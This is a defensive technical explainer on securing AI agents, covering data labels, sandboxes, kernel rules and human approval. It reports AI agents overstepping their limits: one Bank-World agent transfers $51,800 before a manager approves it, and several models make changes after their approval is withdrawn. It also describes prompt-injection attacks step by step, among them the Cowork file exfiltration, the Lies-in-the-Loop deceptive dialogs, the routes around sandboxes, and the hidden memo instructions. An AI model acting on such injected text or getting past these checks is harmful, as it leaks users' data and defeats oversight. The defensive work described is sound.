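The sign `:-` means "if", and a comma means "and". The first rule marks the ledger as secret. The second marks anything that depends on something secret. Datalog applies this rule repeatedly, so the mark passes from the ledger to the model's message and then to the support call. The third rule blocks the call.

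The graph is more precise than a chronological list of events. If one agent reads the ledger while another writes to the payment company, the second agent's message is secret only if information passed from the first agent to the second. An unnecessary arrow can block a harmless call, and a missing arrow can allow a leak.

The paper's main example uses a weaker rule that blocks a message to an outside party only if it depends on both secret and untrusted data. This stops prompt injection and permits more work. It would not stop an agent from reading a ledger that contains no untrusted text and sending it to the wrong company by mistake.

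Palumbo and colleagues tested this weaker rule with GPT-4.1-mini and a document that told the agent to email top-secret files to an outsider. The agent sent the files in all five trials when it had only a written instruction not to leak data. With the rule in force, it never sent them and completed a harmless version of the task every time. The test covered one attack on one small model, so it shows that the mechanism works but gives little evidence of how often it would fail.

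### Removing permissions after a protected read

The Trust Ratchet, part of Silverlock's design for Cloudflare, permanently removes permissions from a whole task once a protected event happens, without tracking influence. The operator lists the protected events beforehand, along with the permissions that each one removes. Even a person cannot restore the lost permissions, so work that needs them has to start as a newly authorised task.

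Silverlock illustrates the ratchet with a finance agent that runs every night. It collects a settlement report from a payment processor, compares it with two ledgers and posts a summary to the finance team's channel. It can also contact the processor's support desk about certain exceptions.

A scheduler dispatches the task. Before the agent runs, the access engine applies the intersection rule to limit what the agent may do over the next ten minutes. The agent's token is bound to a key held by the harness, and the model gets no general tool for making web requests or sending messages.

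When the agent requests the processor's report, which the policy classifies as protected, the harness withholds it while the system switches the task to a restricted state. The system cancels outdated work, closes network connections the task may no longer use, and waits for every component that enforces the policy to confirm the change. If any component doesn't confirm, the agent doesn't get the report. Without this pause, a call already in progress could carry protected data out through a path that was about to close.

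The agent reads the ledgers, and a memo in one of them contains an instruction to attach the full account history to a support case. The agent tries to do so. The harness rejects the call, and the network separately blocks a direct connection to the same destination.

| Operation | At dispatch | After the protected read |
|---|---|---|
| Collect the processor's report | Permitted | Removed |
| Read the two ledgers | Permitted | Permitted |
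| Contact the processor's support desk | Permitted | Removed |
| Post the summary to the finance channel | Permitted | Permitted |

The agent can still post its summary, but only through an opaque identifier, so it cannot put the account history there either. The attack therefore fails even though the model obeyed the memo.

This is a design example, not a measured result, but it shows how much useful work the ratchet can block. The support desk handles exceptions, but the agent loses access to it before comparing the report with the ledgers, which is when it would find most discrepancies. The agent would need a new task to report one. That task would also start in the restricted state if it received the protected figures, unless an authorized person had first reclassified them.

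With FIDES, the agent could keep the report in a variable and still contact the support desk about something unrelated. The ratchet lacks that flexibility, but its rule is simpler, and an operator can check it by reading a short list of events and permissions. The ratchet still depends on the harness, the network and the access engine coordinating reliably.

### The cost in completed tasks

The other three designs have test results. The table gives results for four sets of rules tested with GPT-4o on AgentDojo. Task completion figures come from runs without an attack, and those from Costa and colleagues are averages over AgentDojo's four settings.

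| Protection | Tasks completed without it | Tasks completed with it | Successful attacks without it | Successful attacks with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label rules alone (Costa and colleagues) | 84.3% | 41.9% | 152 | 0 |
| FIDES (Costa and colleagues) | 84.3% | 50.0% | 152 | 0 |
| FIDES's rules in FORGE (Palumbo and colleagues) | 83.7% | 33.2% | 14.1% | 0.6% |
| FORGE's own rules (Palumbo and colleagues) | 83.7% | 62.5% | 14.1% | 0.9% |

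Costa and colleagues say that FIDES completes 8% more tasks than a basic agent under the same label rules. Its task completion rate was about 34 percentage points lower than an unprotected agent's. Its lead over the basic agent grew to 16% with o1, a reasoning model that was better at working with variables.

The labels in this test were also unusually well chosen. Costa and colleagues marked a field as untrusted if at least one of AgentDojo's attacks used it. A real operator has no list of the attacks to come, and must either mark more data as untrusted, which blocks more work, or risk missing a field that an attacker uses.

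These rules are meant to refuse some of the lost tasks. Several banking tasks, for example, ask the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it. If the file is untrusted, the label rules treat those instructions like an injected command.

The third row is only a partial replication of FIDES. FORGE doesn't alter the agent, so it apparently applied the label rules without hiding data in variables, and the result is closer to the first row than the second. FORGE's own rules do better because they depend on whether the user requested the action and where its target came from, so a call can go ahead even after the agent has read something untrusted. Palumbo and colleagues wrote those rules and ran the comparison themselves.

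Peters-Gill and colleagues tested CaMeL with newer models on AssetOpsBench, a set of industrial maintenance tasks. Giving each agent its own CaMeL protection reduced the share of completed tasks by 21.6 percentage points on average across five models, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest, Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Most failures happened because the agent discovered only partway through that it needed a step missing from its plan. The researchers switched off CaMeL's data policies for these tests, so the figures reflect only the effect of the fixed plan, and real policies would refuse additional calls. The study isn't fully independent, since one of its authors also worked on the original CaMeL.

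CaMeL's benefit depended heavily on the model. In a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, it reduced the share of attacks that succeeded from 36.1% to 0.5% for GPT-4.1 and from 1.5% to zero for Fable 5. No attack succeeded against GPT-5.5 even without CaMeL. On these figures, a company using GPT-5.5 with CaMeL would complete fewer tasks with no measured gain in security.

However, the attacks in AgentDojo are well known by now, and *The Devil is in the Context* (2026) reports that a recent model resisted every AgentDojo attack selected for the test, but that newly generated attacks succeeded 17.5% of the time. CaMeL cut this to 2.5%, the lowest rate of any defence tested, but the agent completed only 27.5% of its tasks. With PromptArmor, which uses a model to filter out injected text, 7.5% of attacks succeeded and the agent completed 90% of its tasks. All these percentages are multiples of 2.5,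 which suggests about 40 cases. If so, CaMeL stopped only two more attacks than PromptArmor, too few to establish that it is safer.

CaMeL's drawbacks are easier to justify for an agent like the one that reconciles the accounts, which follows the same steps every night and handles data the company must not leak. For a general assistant, being unable to change the plan after reading the first email is a serious limitation.

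### Labels that spread or disappear

Labels become stricter as an agent works, because a result can never be less restricted than its inputs. The total of the September refunds inherits the ledger's label, even if the shop would be willing to publish that total. Unless someone authorises a less strict label, a long task can reach a point where the agent is not allowed to send anything to anyone.

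Many harnesses make this worse by replacing the older part of a conversation with a summary when it gets too long. Shah and Kathrotia point out that a single untrusted web page can then make the whole summary untrusted. They suggest summarising trusted and untrusted material separately, recording a source for each claim, or replacing old results with placeholders instead of summarising them.

The opposite fault, losing restrictions that should still apply, is more dangerous. Agents with long-term memory often merge old notes, and the merged note may lose its sources' restrictions. Shah and Kathrotia cite a study that found this in 48 of 49 combinations of memory system and model. Storing a label with each memory eliminated the resulting unauthorised actions. Labels must also persist between sessions. Otherwise, an attacker can have the agent save the ledger to memory in one session and send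 it out in a later one, an attack that Muruaga's system did not stop.

The labels must come from trusted code. If the system infers a text's source from its content, an attacker can write a false source into it. Shah and Kathrotia describe a test in which one planted line defeated such a check in most of the runs it would otherwise have flagged. Linking each result to the tool call that produced it solved the problem.

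### Classification and approved recipients

None of these designs can detect by itself that a ledger is confidential, so somebody has to classify the data or write a rule that does. For email, Costa and colleagues suggest letting the sender and recipients of a message read anything derived from it. A shared folder is harder to classify, because it may contain both a lunch menu and a list of salaries. If the shop forgets to mark a copy of the ledger as confidential, the agent can send that copy to the payment company without breaking a rule.

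The agent's own reply can also leak data. In FORGE's AgentDojo tests, the attacks that still had an effect worked through the agent's final answer, which FORGE did not check. Replies matter most when several people share a session, as Priya and the trainee did. Silverlock suggests comparing the labels with the rights of the person asking, both before data reaches the model and before the agent sends its answer. He knows of no widely deployed system that does all of this.

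Labels also cannot protect data from someone who has permission to receive it. If an attacker takes over the account of an employee in the finance channel, the employee is still a permitted reader, and the policy allows the agent to post there. In Silverlock's example, the attacker would see only a status and some totals, whereas an agent that could write freely to the channel might post the whole ledger.

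## Closing the routes around the intermediary

The shop's refund cap, its Cedar policy and its data labels only work if the agent's requests go through the intermediary. An agent with a shell tool can write code that goes around it. There are three common routes:

- **A direct connection.** A script can send the ledger to any address that the sandbox can reach. The tool call says only "run this script", so the policy has no recipient to check.
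- **A key on the disk.** If a script finds the payment key in a file and can also open a connection, it can call the payment company itself, and the €100 cap no longer applies.
- **The cloud's identity service.** Cloud companies run a service at a fixed internal address, often 169.254.169.254, that gives programs on a machine temporary credentials for that machine's account. A script that can reach this address can get a key even if nobody has stored one in the sandbox. The key permits whatever the operator lets the machine do.

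Silverlock writes that even perfect checks on tool calls are useless if the agent can still open its own connection. In 2026, AI companies disclosed that agents had reached outside systems during testing.

Pluto Security looked for ways around the network controls from inside Anthropic's hosted agent containers and published its results in April 2026. The containers could not look up domain names directly, and a firewall blocked connections to IP addresses, including the identity service's, even after the testers removed the proxy settings. The only way out was through a proxy that required a signed token with every request. None of the attempts to bypass it worked. However, the proxy forwarded requests to any host on the internet by default, and developers who followed the quickstart guide got this setting. Pluto Security recommends switching to a list of permitted hosts before changing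 anything else.

### The life of a sandbox

Suppose the shop wants its agent to analyse September's sales with scripts that it writes itself. The operator could create a container for this one task with a command like the following, adapted from Anthropic's *Securely deploying AI agents*:

```
docker run --rm \
  --read-only --cap-drop ALL --user 1000:1000 \
  --volume /srv/sales/september:/data:ro \
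  --tmpfs /work:size=500m \
  --network none \
  --volume /run/runner.sock:/run/runner.sock \
  --memory 2g --pids-limit 100 \
  sales-agent
```

The container is created from a fixed image that the agent cannot change, and the agent's programs run as a user without special privileges. They still share the host's kernel, the core of the operating system, so a flaw in the kernel could let them out. Two alternatives isolate the programs more strongly. gVisor intercepts their requests to the kernel and handles most of them itself. It barely slows pure computation, but Anthropic warns that work that opens many files can run 10 to 200 times slower. The other alternative is a virtual machine, which has its own kernel. Firecracker, a lightweight system for running virtual machines, can start one in under 125 milliseconds.

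The agent gets one folder of sales data, which it can read but not change. It could still read any keys in the folder, so the operator has to remove them first. A symbolic link is a file that points to another path, and one inside the folder could lead to a file outside it. Anthropic therefore advises that software that shares folders should follow such links before it checks the path. This doesn't help with hard links, which give one file two equally valid names. Docker's *Isolation layers* warns that an agent can use a hard link in a shared folder to read and modify a file that also has a name elsewhere on the computer.

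The setting `--network none` blocks every outside connection, including access to the identity service and domain name lookups. Blocking lookups matters because a script can put stolen data into the name it looks up, and the attacker's name server then receives it.

The agent's one route out is the file `runner.sock`, a socket through which programs on the same computer can exchange data. The shop's action runner listens at the other end, so the agent can request a refund but cannot contact the payment company. The operator has to choose the socket carefully. Docker's control socket, for example, would give the agent full access to the host's Docker environment, letting it start a new container with fewer restrictions.

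The container can use at most 2 GB of memory and run at most 100 processes, so a runaway script cannot exhaust the host. The command sets no time limit, so the harness has to stop the container after a set time, such as ten minutes.

When the task ends, Docker deletes the container, and the temporary files in `/work` disappear because they existed only in memory. The agent has to submit its report through the runner before then.

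Programming agents usually need to leave files behind, and those files can be dangerous after the sandbox is gone. If a developer shares a project folder directly, the agent can plant a Git hook, a script that Git runs automatically at certain moments. The next time the developer commits a change, the script runs outside the sandbox with the developer's access. Hooks don't appear in Git's usual list of changes, so the developer can easily miss one. Build files and editor settings can also run commands.

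Docker offers a clone mode that prevents this. The agent works on a private copy of the project inside a virtual machine, and the developer fetches and reviews the changes. The agent can still read the whole original folder, including key files that Git ignores. Docker can also create a sandbox with no shared project folder, which suits work that doesn't start from existing files.

Hostile instructions can also remain after the sandbox is gone. Anthropic points out that if an injected instruction gets into the agent's memory or a project's notes, the agent loads it again in every new session.

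### Three arrangements at Anthropic

In May 2026, Anthropic compared how it isolates three of its products. The chat service claude.ai runs code on Anthropic's servers. Claude Code works on a developer's machine, and Claude Cowork, an assistant for office work, uses a virtual machine on the user's desktop.

| | claude.ai | Claude Code | Claude Cowork |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolation | A temporary container with gVisor | Operating system limits on shell commands | A virtual machine with its own kernel |
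| Files within reach | Only those in the session | Commands can read widely but write only in the workspace | Only the folders that the user shares |
| Cost | Starting a container, and no lasting workspace | Little delay, but the user must be able to judge commands | Starting a virtual machine, which company security software cannot see into |
| Damage that remains possible | Harm to the session's files, or to Anthropic's servers if the container fails | Changes to the workspace, and leaks of readable files through permitted hosts | Changes to or leaks of the shared folders, and misuse of connected services |

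The server container best protects the user's computer because no code runs on it. It is also the least useful of the three for work on local files. Its main risk is that one customer's code might reach another customer's data.

Claude Code's sandbox uses controls built into macOS and Linux. Anthropic explains that any program started by a command inherits the same limits, so a script cannot escape them by launching another program. The sandbox blocks network access by default, and its limits let Claude Code ask for permission less often. But Anthropic notes that the built-in sandbox covers only shell commands. File tools, MCP servers and hooks run directly on the developer's machine unless the developer puts all of Claude Code in a container or virtual machine. A process outside the sandbox decides whether each command runs inside it, so an injected prompt or a tired user can get a command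 to run without the limits.

Anthropic chose a virtual machine for Cowork because its users are less likely to understand shell commands. A permission prompt offers little protection if the user cannot tell whether `find . -name "*.tmp" -exec rm {} \;` is safe. That command deletes every file ending in `.tmp` in a folder and its subfolders. Users can share a folder as read-only, writable, or writable without deletion.

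At first, the agent loop ran inside Cowork's virtual machine, so any failure at startup made the product unusable. Anthropic moved the loop outside but kept code execution inside. It considers the effect on security minimal because the virtual machine still restricts the files and network available to that code. Anthropic also moved local MCP servers outside, partly because some need to work with other programs on the computer. A malicious server therefore has the same access as ordinary software installed by the user, and Anthropic lets administrators decide which servers to permit.

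### Files sent out through an allowed domain

Cowork's virtual machine could connect only to a list of approved domains. In January 2026, two days after the product's preview release, PromptArmor's *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* described how to get files out anyway. Anthropic confirms how the attack worked:

1. The user shares a folder that contains a malicious file. The file holds hidden instructions and a key to the attacker's own Anthropic account.
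2. Claude reads the file and follows the instructions.
3. Claude reads other files in the folder and calls Anthropic's file-upload service with the attacker's key.
4. The proxy sees that the destination is `api.anthropic.com`. Cowork cannot work without this domain, so it is on the list, and the proxy forwards the request.
5. Anthropic's server accepts the key and saves the files in the attacker's account.

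Every component worked as designed. Keeping the user's credentials out of the virtual machine made no difference because the attacker supplied the credential. Anthropic lists the attack among the risks it missed, whereas PromptArmor says the attack exploited "known-but-unresolved" flaws in Claude's environment for running code.

Anthropic fixed this by adding a proxy that decrypts traffic to its API and forwards only requests that carry the virtual machine's own session token, so a request with the attacker's key now fails. The proxy also blocks headers that would make Anthropic's server fetch data from elsewhere. Anthropic put the proxy inside the virtual machine because its servers cannot tell a Cowork request from any other customer's request.

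That location is also a weakness, because an agent that gained administrator rights inside the virtual machine could presumably interfere with the proxy. By Anthropic's count, only two of Cowork's six main isolation mechanisms are outside the virtual machine's kernel and would survive such a takeover.

Anthropic concludes that a list of allowed domains should be seen as a grant of capabilities. An attacker can use every function that the agent can reach through an allowed domain. For example, an operator may allow `api.anthropic.com` so that the agent can consult a model, but the same domain accepts file uploads to any account. Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code warns that data can leak through broad domains such as `github.com`.

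A proxy that doesn't decrypt traffic may fail to identify the site a program is reaching. The proxy in Claude Code's sandbox relies on the host name that the program supplies. In domain fronting, a program gives an allowed name for the connection and puts a different name inside the encrypted request. If both sites use the same content delivery network, that network passes the request to the site named inside it.

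An operator can restrict requests to particular accounts, methods and paths, but this requires a proxy that decrypts the traffic. The shop's refunds go through an adapter, so its sandbox needs no allowed domains. A programming agent is harder to run without allowed domains because it often has to download software packages.

### Settings that ran before the user agreed

A sandbox also fails if hostile code runs before the sandbox exists. In *Caught in the Hook*, Donenfeld and Vanunu (2026) of the security company Check Point describe three such flaws in Claude Code. They reported each flaw to Anthropic before publishing it.

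Claude Code reads some of its settings from a file inside the project, `.claude/settings.json`, so that a team can share them. Anyone who can change the project can also change that file. When a developer opened an unfamiliar project, Claude Code asked whether to trust the folder only after it had read the settings and acted on some of them.

| What the settings did | When it happened | Reported | Fixed | Repair |
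|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defined a hook, a command that Claude Code runs automatically | After the user accepted a general prompt that didn't mention hooks | July 2025 | August 2025 | A clearer warning |
| Approved the project's own MCP servers, whose startup commands then ran | Before the user could answer the prompt | September 2025 | September 2025 | The servers wait for the user's approval |
| Changed the address to which Claude Code sends its API requests | Before the user could answer the prompt | October 2025 | December 2025 | Claude Code sends no requests until the user agrees |

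Anthropic writes that the hook ran before the prompt appeared, while Donenfeld and Vanunu say that they clicked "Yes, proceed" first. The two companies may be describing different reports. Their accounts of the second flaw do not conflict. GCVE (2025), a public database of software flaws, lists Claude Code versions before 1.0.111 as able to run a project's code before the user accepted the prompt.

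The third flaw exposed the developer's API key to the attacker, because every request to the false address included the key. Donenfeld and Vanunu found that such a key also gave access to files that colleagues had uploaded to the same workspace. The service blocked direct downloads of those files, so the researchers had Claude make a copy and downloaded that.

Operators set `ANTHROPIC_BASE_URL` to send Claude Code's model requests through their own proxy. Whoever controls this setting chooses the intermediary, so operators should set it where neither the project nor the agent can override it.

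Anthropic's general fix is to read and run nothing from a project's settings until the user has agreed. It advises other developers to treat opening a project like receiving a request from the internet. The fix leaves the decision to the user, who may click "yes" just to look at the code. Opening unfamiliar projects in a disposable virtual machine is safer because a mistaken "yes" exposes much less.

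### Enforcement in the operating system

Even without a network route or an exposed key, the agent can get a forbidden command past the harness by putting it in a script. If a project requires running the tests before every commit, the harness can block a tool call that contains `git commit`, but not a call that runs a `finish.sh` script containing that command.

Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ActPlane*, enforce such rules in the Linux kernel. Every program has to ask the kernel to start another program, open a file or make a connection. ActPlane uses eBPF, a Linux feature for running small, pre-checked programs inside the kernel, to examine these requests. A simple rule looks like this:

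```
kill exec "git" "commit" unless after exec "go" "test" exits 0
```

The rule blocks a commit unless the tests have run and passed. The full version also requires that nobody has edited the code since the tests ran. The rule applies whether the agent types the commit command itself or a script runs it.

ActPlane also labels processes, files and connections, much as FIDES labels data in a conversation. If a script reads the ledger, the ledger's label passes to the script's process, to any copy it writes and to any program that reads the copy. A rule can then stop these programs from connecting to an outside address.

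Labels accumulate, so ActPlane lets an agent start a subprocess that doesn't inherit them. This keeps long tasks workable, but a model that has read the ledger might retype its contents in the new process, where the old labels no longer apply.

Rules can have three effects. `block` refuses an operation before it happens, `kill` ends the process afterwards, and `notify` only sends the agent a message. `kill` can act too late to prevent a data leak, because the process may already have sent the ledger. *Enforcement of In-Kernel Stateful Security Policies via eBPF* (2026) presents a related system, BPFence, which distinguishes events the kernel can prevent from events it can only observe. BPFence rejects any policy that the kernel could not enforce.

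Zheng and colleagues studied the instruction files of 64 popular software projects and found 1,361 rules for agents. ActPlane could enforce 607 of them, or 45%. Most of the others concerned the contents of files or the agent's style and reasoning. Many rules also leave out necessary details, such as which command runs the tests.

Zheng and colleagues therefore let the agent write its own ActPlane rules, since it has already read the project. The agent can add restrictions but cannot remove any that the operator loaded before it started. Only the operator's rules protect against a hijacked agent, because such an agent could write useless rules of its own.

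The researchers tested 38 rules, each with three recorded runs that broke the rule and two that followed it. In the runs that broke the rule, the agent did so directly, through a script, or through a file that appeared harmless. Another agent then continued from each recording, so the test also measured whether that agent corrected itself after a warning.

| Protection | Violations that the agent corrected (of 114) | Compliant runs handled wrongly (of 76) |
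|---|---|---|
| A model judges each tool call | 44 | 28 |
| Fixed patterns applied to tool calls | 38 | 28 |
| FIDES | 41 | 24 |
| ActPlane without explanations | 27 | 1 |
| ActPlane | 86 | 18 |

ActPlane detected 77.2% of the violations, while the three systems that check tool calls detected 34–40%. All the systems did about equally well on direct violations, so ActPlane's lead comes from the indirect ones, which made up two-thirds of the violations by design. The figures don't show how often agents take indirect routes in ordinary work, though programming agents write and run scripts all the time.

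When ActPlane explained the rule to agents, they corrected themselves after 97.7% of detected violations. Without explanations, it still detected 75.4% of violations, but agents corrected themselves after only 31.4% of those detections. Millstone and colleagues' proxy withholds its reasons so that a hijacked agent cannot learn the policy. ActPlane's results suggest that this precaution also makes an honest agent much less likely to correct itself.

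Explanations also seem to have misled some agents that had done nothing wrong. Compliant runs went wrong 18 times with explanations and once without. Zheng and colleagues attribute 17 of the 18 to overly broad rules. ActPlane's detection rate rose to 94.7% after the agent that wrote the rules revised them once, but that agent had seen the missed violations, and the researchers retested on the same ones.

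A separate test used 361 workplace tasks whose instructions called for something unsafe, such as copying credentials to an outsider. Without ActPlane, the agent did the unsafe thing in 106 tasks. ActPlane stopped 78 of these, or 74%. The 28 it missed involved harmful messages, harmful file contents or changes made inside another service, such as a database. ActPlane also intervened in 16% of the tasks in which the agent had acted safely without it.

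For that test, a model wrote the rules from the task descriptions, which often named the dangerous file or command. Stopping a prompt injection would be harder, because the model would have to write the rules without seeing the attacker's hidden text.

With 32 rules, ActPlane slowed a replay of an agent's work by 1.9% and the compilation of the Linux kernel by 6.5%. The overhead stayed below 8.4% with 100 rules. These tests triggered no rules, so the figures exclude the overhead of handling a violation. With 100 rules, opening a file took 13.4 microseconds instead of 0.58, but an agent spends far longer waiting for its model.

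### What each place can observe

An operator can put checks in the harness, a gateway or the operating system, and the service that receives the request may have checks too. Each has different information:

| Place | What it can observe | What it misses | How an agent can get around it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harness | The operation, its arguments and the conversation | What a script does once it starts | Put the action in a script, or exploit a bug in the harness |
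| Gateway | The calls of many agents and whom they act for | Files and programs inside the sandbox | Connect by another route, or misuse an allowed domain |
| Operating system | Programs, files and connections, including those of scripts | The user's identity, and the meaning of an encrypted request | Use a program that the rule doesn't name, or exploit a flaw in the kernel |
| Receiving service | The credential and the full request, whatever route it took | Whether a person or an agent sent it, and why | Use a valid credential |

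Suppose a hijacked agent runs a script that uploads the ledger to an approved domain using the attacker's key. The harness observes only the script's name. The gateway allows the upload because the domain is approved, and the receiving service accepts it because the key is valid. The operating system can detect that the program has read the ledger, so a labelling rule there could block the connection. If the agent instead requests a €900 refund through the runner, the operating system detects only an ordinary message to an approved socket, but the runner can read the amount.

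Tigera's *Multi-Layer Policy for Securing AI Agents* recommends checks at both the gateway and the kernel for this reason. Tigera, which sells security software, translates one set of Cedar policies for both places. This gives the operator fewer rules to review, but a mistake in a rule is likely to affect both checks.

Silverlock proposes that the harness and network controls fail independently where possible, so that an attacker who exploits a bug in the harness is still constrained by the network controls. Both still depend on the same task policy and the same record of what the agent has accessed, so they should refuse requests if that shared system fails.

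The agent cannot bypass the receiving service's checks, because that service carries out the action. Railway's 48-hour delay on volume deletions, for example, now applies to every caller. But the shop cannot add such a check to a payment company's system, and many services offer only broad permissions.

For the sales agent, `--network none` is the best place to start, because that one setting blocks direct connections and access to the identity service, whatever scripts the agent writes. Kernel rules are more worthwhile for a programming agent, which needs a shell and some internet access.

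## Approval, timing, undo and records

Human approval is useful when the relevant facts aren't in any record or nobody could have written the rule beforehand. For example, the shop's policy refuses customer refunds over €100, but some customers deserve more. Suppose a customer paid €120 for a lamp, order 5307, and sends a photo of it in pieces. The policy can check who placed the order and how much of the payment hasn't been refunded, but a clerk has to assess the photo. The clerk can compare it with the lamp the shop sent, or phone the carrier, before deciding whether to approve the refund.

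Besides allowing or denying a request, the policy therefore needs to be able to hold it until a suitable person decides. *Provable Authority* (2026), a proposed protocol for authorising transactions, requires the approver to have independent authority over the transaction, so a trainee who is not allowed to refund €120 cannot approve that refund either. The approval covers one transaction and does not change the agent's standing permissions. The system described in *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) denies a request if nobody answers within a fixed time.

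### Approval fatigue

Claude Code originally asked users for approval before every file change, shell command and network connection. Anthropic found that users approved about 93% of these prompts, and says that people pay less attention to each prompt as they see more of them. It has since added a sandbox, which made many prompts unnecessary, and auto mode, in which a classifier decides whether to let an action run. The figures below are Anthropic's measurements of its own product.

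| Figure | What it counts | What it doesn't show |
|---|---|---|
| About 93% | Prompts that users approved | How many approvals were mistakes |
| 84% | The fall in the number of prompts after the sandbox arrived | Whether users read the remaining prompts more carefully |
| About 0.4% | Harmless commands that the classifier blocked | How many harmful actions it missed |
| About 17% | Overeager actions, which go beyond what the user wanted, that the classifier missed | How it performs against a deliberate attacker |

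The 93% approval rate is weaker evidence of fatigue than it first seems, because most commands are harmless and a careful user would also approve nearly all of them. The share of harmful commands that users approve would be better evidence.

The last two rows have different denominators. The classifier would block about 40 of 10,000 harmless commands and let about 17 of 100 overeager actions run. *What You Approve Is What Executes* (Weng, 2026) cites an independent stress test of auto mode that also found substantial miss rates, especially when it was unclear how much the user had authorised.

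Experienced users of Claude Code let actions run automatically about twice as often as new users, but they also interrupt the agent more often. This approach can work for code edits, which a developer can watch and reverse, but not for a refund, which has already been sent by the time anybody interrupts.

The better remedy is to request approval less often. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) surveyed 15 commercial systems that use approval prompts and found that most prompt for individual commands or calls. OpenAI's Codex instead prompts when an operation would cross the sandbox's boundary. The shop can let its policy handle refunds up to €100 and send only larger ones to a clerk, who might then see three requests a day instead of three hundred.

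### What the approver sees

Approval gives little protection if the agent writes the description that the person approves. Weng examines an attack called Lies-in-the-Loop, which the security company Checkmarx published in 2025. A hijacked agent describes a dangerous command as harmless, pushes the dangerous part off the screen with filler, or encodes it so that the person can't read it. In Weng's example, the dialog shows a request to apply recommended editor settings, but the command downloads and runs a program from the attacker's site.

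Weng's remedy is a mediator outside the agent. It intercepts the command, decodes it, reads any script the command calls and builds the dialog from what it finds. If it cannot classify a command, it marks it "uninspectable" and asks the user. It also ties each approval to a hash of the exact action and refuses any other action presented under that approval.

Weng tested a prototype on two public collections. GTFOBins lists ways to abuse ordinary Unix programs, and the prototype let 10.0% of its 1,330 commands through without a prompt, all of them using programs on the prototype's list of trusted tools. The other collection, tldr-pages, contains 28,798 examples of normal use, and the prototype marked 87.0% of them uninspectable, mostly because the tool wasn't on the list. Shortening the list would let fewer abuses through but trigger even more prompts, and users who see a warning on nearly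 nine ordinary commands in ten will soon ignore it. The prototype refused all three attempts to swap the action after approval. However, Weng assumed rather than built the parts that stop an agent from going around the mediator or drawing over its dialog.

A narrow operation avoids most of this difficulty. The runner can show the clerk the order, card and amount from the frozen request, and put the agent's explanation in a separate box labeled as the agent's. *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) tests this kind of display with programs and 15 language models in place of human approvers. Weng didn't test people either, so neither study shows that an accurate dialog leads people to better decisions.

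### Changes between approval and execution

Even an accurate approval dialog can be out of date by the time the action runs. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) collects 17 fixed security advisories for the agent products Cursor, OpenClaw and Claude Code. In 12 of them, the product did something the approval had never covered, although nothing had changed since the approval. Cursor, for example, showed users a command without some of its arguments. In the other five, the approval still applied after something relevant had changed. For example, OpenClaw would run an approved command even after someone had rewritten the script it called. Thirteen of the 17 advisories concern OpenClaw, so they don't show how common the problem is across products.

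For the shop, three things can change while a refund waits:

| What changes | Example | What detects it |
|---|---|---|
| The arguments | The agent raises the amount from €120 to €210 | A digest of the frozen request |
| The record | A clerk refunds the order by hand | A fresh look at the order |
| Somebody's authority | The approver changes jobs or withdraws the approval | A fresh look at the approver's rights and the approval |

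*Bank-World* (2026), a set of simulated banking tasks for agents, contains a clear case of changed arguments. A manager approved a transfer of $43,650. The agent, which ran on Google's Gemini, then found evidence for a larger sum and requested approval for $51,800. It read that the new request was still pending, and 85 seconds later it transferred the $51,800. The manager approved the larger sum about three minutes after the transfer. The simulated bank allowed the transfer because it didn't link transfers to approvals.

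If a clerk approves a message to "all customers with open complaints", the list may have grown by the time the runner sends the message. *Approve the Effect, Not the Tool Call* calls this stale consent and proposes a dry run of the action, so that people approve its effect instead of the tool call.

Santos-Grueiro requires a single approval to satisfy every condition when the action takes effect. Suppose Dana approves the refund when the order is at version 7. The order changes to version 8, and Priya approves the refund for that version but then withdraws her approval. A program that checks each condition separately could find that Dana's approval is still in force and that Priya's is for the current version. It would then pay the refund, although neither approval meets both conditions.

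Checking the approval and making the change also have to happen in one indivisible step, because somebody could withdraw the approval between them. This is difficult when different systems hold the approval and the record. Santos-Grueiro has the approval system issue a short-lived, single-use reservation, which the system holding the record uses up as it makes the change. However, a reservation can remain usable until it expires, even if the approver withdraws the approval before then.

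Santos-Grueiro also tested whether agents notice such changes themselves. Five models carried out 18 tasks with instructions to make a change only while its approval and conditions still held. During the task, Santos-Grueiro withdrew the approval or altered one of the conditions. The table shows how often the agent completed the task with an unauthorised change when no system checked the change.

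| Model | No signal | The agent receives a notice | The agent can query the status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26 of 36 | 15 of 36 | 26 of 36 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 36 | 10 of 36 | 32 of 36 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 of 36 | 1 of 36 | 2 of 36 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 of 36 | 0 of 36 | 22 of 36 |

Fable has fewer runs because Anthropic's service refused the others. Notices worked well for the three strongest models. A status tool mainly helped GPT, which used it after the change in 34 of 36 runs, while Sonnet used it in 12. But a notice can't help if the approval disappears after the agent last looks, so the system still needs to check the approval itself.

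With Santos-Grueiro's check in place, no unauthorised change went through. This follows from the design, because the test judged changes by the same rule that the system enforced. A more informative result is that refusals didn't always end the work. In a set of coding tasks, GPT, Fable and Sonnet weren't told that they had lost approval to publish to the live site. After the refusal, they published to a staging site in 11 of 12 runs, as their instructions allowed. The check added less than a millisecond on average, but it rejects authorisations that name an old version of a record. When 16 workers tried to update one record at once, one succeeded and the other 15 needed new authorisation.

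**Approval pauses that fail.** Many developers rely on their agent framework to pause for approval. Khan (2026), in *Stop Means Stop*, tested six frameworks, five of which can pause before an action. In all five, if the agent requested two actions together, one could run while the other waited for a decision. For example, the shop's agent might request a refund and a message telling the customer that the money is on its way, and the message could go out before Dana rejects the refund. In 1,200 runs with live models, the model requested actions in this way 215 times, and the fault occurred every time. On ordinary customer-service tasks, the models made their changes one at a time and the fault didn't appear. Khan's repair holds every action at a gate outside the framework, where the shop's runner already sits.

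### A refund above the cap

The shop can combine these checks into one procedure for the €120 refund:

1. **Hold the request.** The runner builds the frozen request, and the policy answers that a clerk must approve it.
2. **Show it.** The runner displays the request to Dana on a page that the agent cannot change.
3. **Sign the digest.** Dana approves, and her device signs the request's digest together with an approval number and an expiry time. If she lowers the amount to €110, the runner builds a new request with a new digest.
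4. **Check again.** Just before execution, the runner recomputes the digest and verifies the signature. It confirms that Dana may still approve the refund, that the agent may still request it and that the order hasn't changed. It then evaluates the policy again with the approval included.
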